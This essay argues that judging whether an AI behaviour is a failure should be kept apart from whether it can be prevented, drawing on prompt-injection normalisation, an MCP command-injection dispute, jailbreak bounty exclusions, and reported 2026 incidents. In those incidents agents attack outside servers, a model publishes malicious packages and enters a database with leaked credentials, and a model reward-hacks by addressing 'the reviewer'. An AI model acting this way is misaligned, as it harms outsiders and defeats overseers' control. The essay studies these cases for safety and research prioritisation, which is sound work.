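Thiokol was working on a better booster joint in 1985 while the shuttle kept flying, and nobody at NASA had concluded that the joint could not be fixed. Challenger is therefore a poor example of the "cannot be prevented" argument, though it does show how deciding how to respond to a behaviour can change people's judgement of whether it is desirable. Calling the risk "acceptable" at first meant that the shuttle should fly before the new joint was ready, but gradually came to mean that the old joint was working.

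### Trusting a system because nothing has gone wrong yet

In a December 2025 essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommends the essay and quotes much of its argument. Rehberger focuses mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page. Companies know that a model may follow those instructions, but they increasingly let models act on such material without a person checking. Usually nothing bad happens, so companies become less careful. Rehberger writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

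The comparison is apt, but the AI case is worse because an attacker, unlike hot gas, can search for a weakness and choose when to use it. A year without a serious attack may mean only that nobody skilled has tried.

Willison describes normalisation as the result of organisations getting away with ignoring safety protocols. That is looser than Vaughan's account, in which people follow the protocols, and the protocols come to allow for the problem. Both patterns may occur in AI companies. OpenAI staff learned in June 2026 that agents were misusing an internal server and let the test run continue, but they may just have underestimated the behaviour rather than come to regard it as normal. AISI comes closer to Vaughan's pattern, since it has admitted being slow to revisit a risk it had accepted before its agents attacked outsiders.

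### "Expected" and "intended" behaviour

Companies sometimes respond to a reported weakness by saying the product is working as designed. In 2026, the security company OX Security reported that software built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) could let attackers run commands on other people's computers. Anthropic created MCP in 2024 as a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected", according to Tom's Hardware.

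The weakness is in how MCP starts a tool on the user's own machine. Suppose a website lets visitors add tools and passes whatever they type to MCP as the command that starts the tool. A visitor could then type a command that copies the site's passwords. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes running commands on six live platforms in this general way. OX says Anthropic answered that the design is a secure default and that developers who build on it are responsible for checking what users type.

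The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's security policy gives a fuller argument about a related case. It lists some behaviours as intentional and "not vulnerabilities". The policy says that when a program starts a tool (a "server") on the same computer, "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Anyone who has chosen to run a hostile program has already lost control of the machine, so a weakness in MCP gives that program no new abilities.

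This is a serious argument about what MCP is for, and it doesn't depend on the weakness being impossible to fix. It applies less well to the website, whose owner never chose to run the visitor's command. The dispute in that case is about who should have blocked the command. OX Security suggests that MCP's official software could accept only commands on an approved list, which would protect every developer. Anthropic can reasonably prefer to leave the check to developers, who know which commands they need. The visitor still has the passwords, regardless of who should have made the check. OX sells security products, so it has an interest in describing the problem as large.

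"Expected" can mean that the designers predicted a behaviour or that they approve of it, and "intended" is ambiguous in the same way. A person who had reported a flaw in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, said Google called the behaviour "intended" in its November 2025 reply. An update to Willison's post quoting this person says Google's page listed similar weaknesses in Antigravity as "known issues" that the company was working to fix. A company has no reason to fix behaviour it approves of, so "intended" probably referred to how Google had filed the report rather than what it wanted from the product.

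Google has kept the two questions apart elsewhere. It pays outsiders who report security flaws, but when it extended the scheme to generative AI in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same jailbreak. And there may be infinitely many jailbreaks, so "fully mitigating them may be completely infeasible".

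After giving that last reason, which could have opened an argument that jailbreaks cannot be prevented, Brown and Jaycox write, "None of these facts change that jailbreaks have real, negative effects", and say that Google keeps working on better defences. Google still excluded jailbreaks and alignment problems from a new scheme it launched in October 2025, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports, but it encouraged people to report them by other means. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* had treated hallucinations similarly, excluding them from rewards and sending them to a separate channel. A company decides how to respond to a problem when it chooses what to pay for, but someone who sees only "out of scope" on a rejected report could easily take it to mean "not a problem".

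### Explanations that need no bias

Companies have a financial interest in what people call a "failure", because a company that admits to one may have to pay for a repair, a refund or a lawsuit. Their lawyers may also learn to link failure with preventability from product liability law. In many American states, someone who sues over a product's design has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A lawyer who says that a chatbot is "not defective" because nobody knows how to build a safer one may therefore be using the legal term correctly, but a colleague who repeats this to mean that the chatbot's answers are fine is making a mistake.

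Denying a failure is not always in a company's interest, though. OpenAI and Anthropic both described their own models' attacks as misaligned, when they could have blamed the test set-up alone. A company may expect that admitting the failure will earn trust, or that outsiders will discover the truth anyway.

Some people hold a different standard for what counts as a failure. The owner of a vending business may think a hard bargain is good business, and MCP's maintainers may believe that checking commands is not the protocol's job. By their standard, there is no failure to excuse. Others can argue that the standard is wrong, but not that these people have confused the two questions.

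Other people may be reacting against exaggeration. After headlines about rogue AI, they may say "it only did what it was told" to mean that the machine has no will of its own. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a careful version of this scepticism. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should control, and objects to treating it as something like a separate species. The essay does not conclude that AI systems never fail, and its comparison with electricity suggests that they can, since faulty wiring can burn down a house without having a will. But someone arguing against the idea of a rebellious machine can easily end up defending what the machine did.

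These explanations predict different things, so an experiment could help to separate them. Researchers might describe a chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose, and ask people first how bad the answer was and then who was to blame. They could then vary the description and compare how bad people judged the answer to be.

| Why people deny that the wrong dose is a failure | What should make them readier to call it one |
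|---|---|
| They have come to accept what seems inevitable | News that a remedy is possible, mainly among people who rely on chatbots |
| They or their employer would pay for the admission | A confidential setting in which the admission costs nothing |
| They hold a different standard | An argument about what the chatbot is for, but not news of a remedy |
| They are reacting against exaggeration | A plain description of the same event, without talk of rogue AI |

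Company records would provide a second kind of evidence. If engineers call a behaviour a serious fault in internal reports while the company tells the public it is expected, commercial interest is the likelier explanation. If the internal reports also treated the behaviour less seriously as harmless incidents accumulated, that would look more like what Vaughan described at NASA. An employee might fit several rows of the table. Answers to a survey about an imaginary patient may also not predict what people say when their own product is at fault.

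The first explanation also implies that asking the two questions separately should weaken the effect. UBC Magic Lab's *Rationalization*, a summary of work by Laurin's research group, explains that people find it harder to rationalise when they can notice themselves doing it.

Even a clear result would not show whether any particular behaviour is a failure. An engineer may defend a product because she is used to its faults, or because her bonus depends on it, and still be right that a reported weakness gives an attacker nothing new. Security companies with products to sell and researchers who need funding also have motives for reporting failures. Trying the attack would show whether the engineer is right.

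## What changes in research priorities when the questions are kept apart

The distinction between whether a behaviour is bad and whether anyone can stop it matters most when people decide what to work on. A laboratory that decides a behaviour is a failure nobody can yet prevent still has reasons to measure it, limit the damage and look for a remedy, which it would not have if it decided the behaviour was not a failure.

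### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, uses a framework for comparing problems that keeps the two questions in separate columns. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines three factors:

- Scale: how much better would the world be if people solved the problem?
- Solvability: what share of the problem would they solve by doubling the resources they spend on it?
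- Neglectedness: how little are they spending on it now?

Multiplying them gives the value of an extra dollar, because the middle terms cancel:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks on outsiders by AI agents do $10 billion of harm a year, and that doubling the $10 million prevention budget would remove 1% of that harm. Suppose also that badly formatted AI spreadsheets do $100 million of harm a year, and that doubling a prevention budget of the same size would remove 10%.

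| Problem | Yearly harm | Share removed by doubling spending | Current spending | Harm prevented per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | $100 million | 10% | $10 million | $1 |
| Attacks | $10 billion | 1% | $10 million | $10 |
| Attacks, once someone finds a better method | $10 billion | 10% | $10 million | $100 |
| Attacks, relabelled "not a failure" | $0 | 1% | $10 million | $0 |
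| Attacks, relabelled, once someone finds a better method | $0 | 10% | $10 million | $0 |

The attacks are much harder to prevent than the formatting errors, but they do so much more harm that a dollar is still better spent on preventing them. If researchers stop counting the attacks as failures, the harm drops out of the calculation, and even a better method of prevention would give nobody a reason to look at the problem again.

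80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, and adds the scores. By its tables, the attacks score 6 + 4 + 8 = 18 and the spreadsheets 2 + 6 + 8 = 16. It treats a gap of three points or less as a close call and is reasonably confident about a gap of four or more, which the better method would produce. A problem that does no harm has no score, since zero has no logarithm.

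People who make the "cannot be prevented" argument in effect count difficulty twice. Difficulty already lowers the solvability figure, and they use it again to set the scale to zero.

A defender could correctly reply that if nobody can do anything about a problem, its solvability is zero, so the product is zero anyway. Nobody should pay for work that has no chance of achieving anything. But few problems are like that once "solving" includes limiting the damage. If nobody can train an agent to leave strangers' computers alone, people can still cut off its internet access. 80,000 Hours also scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it, so a severe problem with a small chance of being solved can still rank highly.

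80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example of a severe but hard problem, and says it causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health in some way. Many scientists think ageing is very hard to prevent. 80,000 Hours calls this a major reason not to work on it "right now", without concluding that ageing is harmless, and says other advantages could outweigh that reason.

80,000 Hours warns that the framework's scores are very imprecise, and people can make a problem look more or less urgent by defining it narrowly or broadly. Solvability is usually the hardest factor to estimate because it depends on future discoveries. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* says that an earlier version of the framework scored solvability qualitatively. A percentage is still a guess, but whoever gives one has to say what doubling the effort would achieve, and others can challenge the number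 when methods improve.

### Targets, tests and records

A team that starts from its tools may write a target that only describes those tools, such as "the agent does not trigger our network filter". If the team states the target first, it might write "the agent leaves systems outside its task alone". That target still applies when the filter fails, and it shows what the filter is for.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related change that Anthropic made after Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). The description in the original prompts was false because someone had left the connection open, but an instruction would still have applied.

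Measuring a problem is useful even before anyone knows how to fix it. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so its pre-release tests gave no warning of the break-ins. It has since added such a test. It has also measured biased reasoning in its models back to the Claude 4 series and found that it has generally declined, with Claude Mythos 5 as an outlier, although Anthropic still doesn't know the root cause.

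Early measurement can also make a problem easier to fix. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It took this as a sign of reward hacking, went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it did not detect the reward hacking until late in training.

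Records of incidents should have separate fields for what happened and why. Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5 break-in shows the reason, because the company changed its explanation between July and September while the facts about the behaviour stayed the same. If the only field had been "type of incident", the July entry would have read "operational failure", and a researcher searching for misbehaving models would have missed it. A fuller record might look like this:

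| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Claude Mythos 5 registered with a disposable email address, published three versions of a malicious package in a public software library, and used a leaked login to enter a security company's database |
| Target | Act only on systems that belong to the task; when unsure, stop and report |
| Departs from target? | Yes |
| Harm | 15 outside systems installed the package; the model gained access to an outsider's database |
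| Cause, as of July 2026 | Internet connection left open by mistake; model believed its targets were simulated |
| Cause, as of September 2026 | The open connection, plus biased reasoning and recklessness; no single root cause found |
| Who answers for it | Anthropic and its testing partner |
| Could anyone have prevented it? | The break-in: yes, by isolating the test. The recklessness: training can reduce it, but as of September 2026 nobody knows how to remove it |
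| Response | Tests paused; isolation, live monitoring and explicit limits added; transcript published |
| Next review | When the next model finishes training, or by March 2027 |

The target, the entry on who answers for it and the review date are illustrative, and the rest comes from Anthropic's published accounts.

The entry on prevention has a date because claims that a behaviour cannot be prevented go out of date. It should also specify who cannot do what, and how much a partial remedy would cost. "Nobody can stop chatbots inventing doses" is hard to check. A more useful entry would be "As of December 2026, our team can halve the number of invented doses only by tripling the cost of each answer." From that, a manager can see what more money would achieve, and next year's team can see what to test again.

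Separate fields won't prevent bad entries. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some flawed training tasks that human reviewers dismissed as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. But if a reviewer has to describe the behaviour before explaining it away, someone else can later disagree with the explanation.

### When prevention fails

Developers who cannot remove a behaviour can often stop it from doing harm. Anthropic checked whether its newer safeguards would have stopped the three break-ins it had studied in depth. The filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters that screen autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. These filters do not make a model less reckless, and they would have worked even if nobody understood the cause of the behaviour.

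Narrower permissions have a similar effect. Under Anthropic's new rules for outside testers, a security test has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model. Before the test, the testers have a model try to escape the test environment under close supervision. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, since agents given an impossible task often look for a way round it.

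Developers can also delay a release, as earlier examples showed, or pause testing or training. Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models, and it paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Some of those tasks were still on hold at the end of August.

Disclosure helps people outside the company. Anthropic notified those affected, published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, and gave METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff. Disclosure can also prompt other companies to check their own records, as OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to do.

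### Slowing down

The most far-reaching response is to develop AI more slowly until safety methods catch up. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the industry, which needs governments and companies to cooperate.

Anthropic has tied the second kind directly to its own incidents. It says that nobody yet knows how to build tests that reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and gives this as one reason to pace development so that safety research has time to improve. People who make the "cannot be prevented" argument start from a similar limit but conclude that there was no failure.

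On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AI company employees asked the US government in an open letter for help with the second kind of pacing. They wanted it to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives, and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 names.

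Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. The employees treated each company's inability to slow down alone as a problem governments could help solve.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the fullest argument for pacing in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for it because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei acknowledges that the attack is "easy to dismiss" because nobody was hurt and it did little economic damage. But he argues that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could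 be capable of taking over the entire internet. The forecast is uncertain, but he is right to judge the behaviour separately from how little damage it did.

Amodei also says he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study, so nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show those faults, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. The case for pacing therefore depends partly on tractability, since a delay is worthwhile only if people can do something useful with it.

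Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and governments might gain the power to block training or releases.

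Anthropic has taken smaller steps on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will try waiting 14 days before using a new leading model for such research, at most a quarter of the wait Amodei proposes for everyone. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei calls this delay substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

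Amodei calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". These are separate claims, and his reasons mostly support the second. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely.

Critics have attacked the proposals on several grounds. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning the rules would serve the companies they regulate. In September he had said that companies worried about speed could slow down on their own, and that product liability should discipline them rather than government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

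Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows, but its rivals carry on. Liability is also least useful for behaviour that nobody can yet prevent, at least where courts require proof of a reasonable alternative design. Sacks's remark about panic concerns the scale of the expected harm. If that harm is small, the whole case for pacing is weaker, and evidence could settle whether it is small.

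Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, which it did in November. That is a good reason to have outsiders check what the company does and says, and evaluators inside companies might help if they are independent. But the company's commercial interests don't cast doubt on whether the incidents were failures.

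In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This objection is about whether alignment can be solved. If careful work isn't enough to align very capable models, waiting 60 to 90 days won't be enough either.

### Goals that nobody can reach

One objection to setting targets without regard to what people can achieve is that pursuing an unreachable goal wastes effort. The best-known test case is Vision Zero, the long-term goal of eliminating deaths and serious injuries in road traffic, which the Swedish parliament adopted in 1997.

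Critics of unattainable goals argue that people lose heart once they realise nothing they do will be enough. *Utopian Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2008) describes a further complaint, that such goals don't help anyone choose between means. The road safety researcher Rune Elvik warned in 1999 that pursuing zero road deaths could take so much money from other kinds of safety that more people would die overall.

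In *Vision Zero*, Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) compared the policy of aiming for zero road deaths with an independent list of criteria for rational goals and concluded that it was not irrational. Edvardsson and Hansson have proposed four such criteria: a goal should be precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating. A goal is approachable if people can get closer to it, even though they may never reach it. Zero deaths is an approachable goal, and so is building a chatbot that never invents a dose.

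Sweden's experience supports both sides to some extent. It set an interim target of at most 270 road deaths in 2007 and missed it. *Management by objectives*, from the Swedish transport administration (Trafikverket), attributes this mainly to too few effective measures, and adds that officials had set the figure without consulting the organisations that would have to achieve it. By 2019 deaths had fallen to 223, close to a later target of 220 for 2020. Vision Zero may not have caused the fall, since cars and medical care also improved, but its distant goal clearly did not stop progress.

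An AI team can keep its target at zero invented doses, but its goal for next year should depend on what it can do and has agreed to do. If managers punish people for missing the target itself, they risk discouraging them. Elvik is also right to warn about money, but a target alone doesn't settle how much to spend.

Vision Zero also shows how people can pursue an ambitious target while accepting that drivers will always make mistakes. Its designers often replace traffic lights with roundabouts, which tend to have more crashes but far fewer deaths because cars go through them more slowly. Cutting off an agent's internet access similarly limits the harm its mistakes can do.

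### Steps towards an ideal that make things worse

A more technical objection comes from the general theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) explains the main result, which is that if people cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting the others may not improve matters and can make them worse.

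In his example, a country brews beer, imports tea and coffee, and cannot change its tariff on coffee. With no other distortions, the ideal would be no tariffs at all. But if tea is a substitute for both beer and coffee, removing the tariff on tea also draws people away from coffee, which they already buy too little of because of its tariff. The best tariff on tea is then above zero but below the one on coffee. If people instead drank more coffee whenever they drank more tea, the best policy would be to subsidise tea.

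Improving an AI can also lead to more harm if people then catch fewer of its remaining errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 wrong doses in 1,000 answers and a pharmacist catches 90% of them, so 2 reach patients. A better chatbot gives 10 wrong doses, but the pharmacist comes to trust it and catches half, so 5 reach patients. *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) gives a real example. In a just world, race would not affect decisions about loans or jobs, so developers removed it from their models' data. The models could still discriminate through details such as postcodes, and developers found the unfairness harder to detect and correct.

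This is a serious warning against assuming that every step towards an ideal helps. It is not an argument against having a standard, because calling the second chatbot a step backwards requires judging that 5 wrong doses are worse than 2. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem likewise requires a measure of how good each outcome is. Developers therefore need to measure the result that matters, which here is the number of wrong doses that reach patients, as well as the part they are improving. Lipsey still recommends improving particular situations one at a time, using theory, evidence and a good deal of judgement.

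Pattison goes further and concludes that alignment can do without a stated ideal. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, train the model on their choices and correct serious faults as they appear. On this view, if an ideal is only a summary of simpler values, developers might as well use those values directly.

Pattison is right that nobody needs a complete theory of justice before training a chatbot. But a normative target can be much more modest, such as "do not deceive strangers". Comparisons without any stated standard can also go wrong. Users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o seemed to like it, and the update was a failure by OpenAI's written standard. Pattison allows that ideals may become more useful for long-term planning and for systems that serve several cultures.

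### Limited money

The most practical objection is that money and researchers are limited, so they should go where they can achieve something. This is right, and the framework already includes it as solvability. Solvability should decide how much of the next budget a problem receives, which methods a team tries and what deadline it accepts. The team should consider it after stating the target and estimating the harm.

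It is usually worth continuing to measure even when tractability is zero. Suppose more spending would now do nothing to reduce the attacks that cause $10 billion of harm a year. A funder with $10 million should then spend it on the spreadsheets and prevent $10 million of harm. But suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that someone will find a way for the same money to remove 10% of the harm from attacks, or $1 billion. A funder who notices can switch and prevent $990 million more. If the funder would otherwise miss the discovery, a test that reveals it is worth up to 1% of that gain, or $9.9 million a year, and might cost a few hundred thousand dollars to run.

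A field also has more options than one funder. 80,000 Hours recommends that a large group spread its people across several problems, because the best opportunities in any one of them run out. It adds that neglect is a good sign only if the reasons for it are bad. Deciding that a severe problem is "not a failure" is a bad reason to drop it, so the next researcher to work on it may find easy progress still to be made.

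There is little public evidence on whether tractability already drives safety work. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which made security a company-wide priority in April 2026. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, transferred some researchers from training models to safeguards, and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

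Anthropic seems to have started this effort because of the problem's severity, having concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. But the work was also tractable, since engineers know how to remove unnecessary access to a system and can tell when they have finished. By Anthropic's own account, the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the break-ins happened. Google went further when it excluded jailbreaks from its payments for reported flaws, giving as one reason that it might never be able to fix them all.

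Two companies' decisions are weak evidence about the whole field, and both are consistent with sensible budgeting. A better test would require each company to publish its known failures, with an estimate of the harm each does, the number of people working on it and the progress they expect. If fewer people were working on severe but difficult failures than those estimates justified, the company would be counting difficulty twice. If nobody was working on them and there was no estimate of harm, someone would probably have stopped classifying them as failures.
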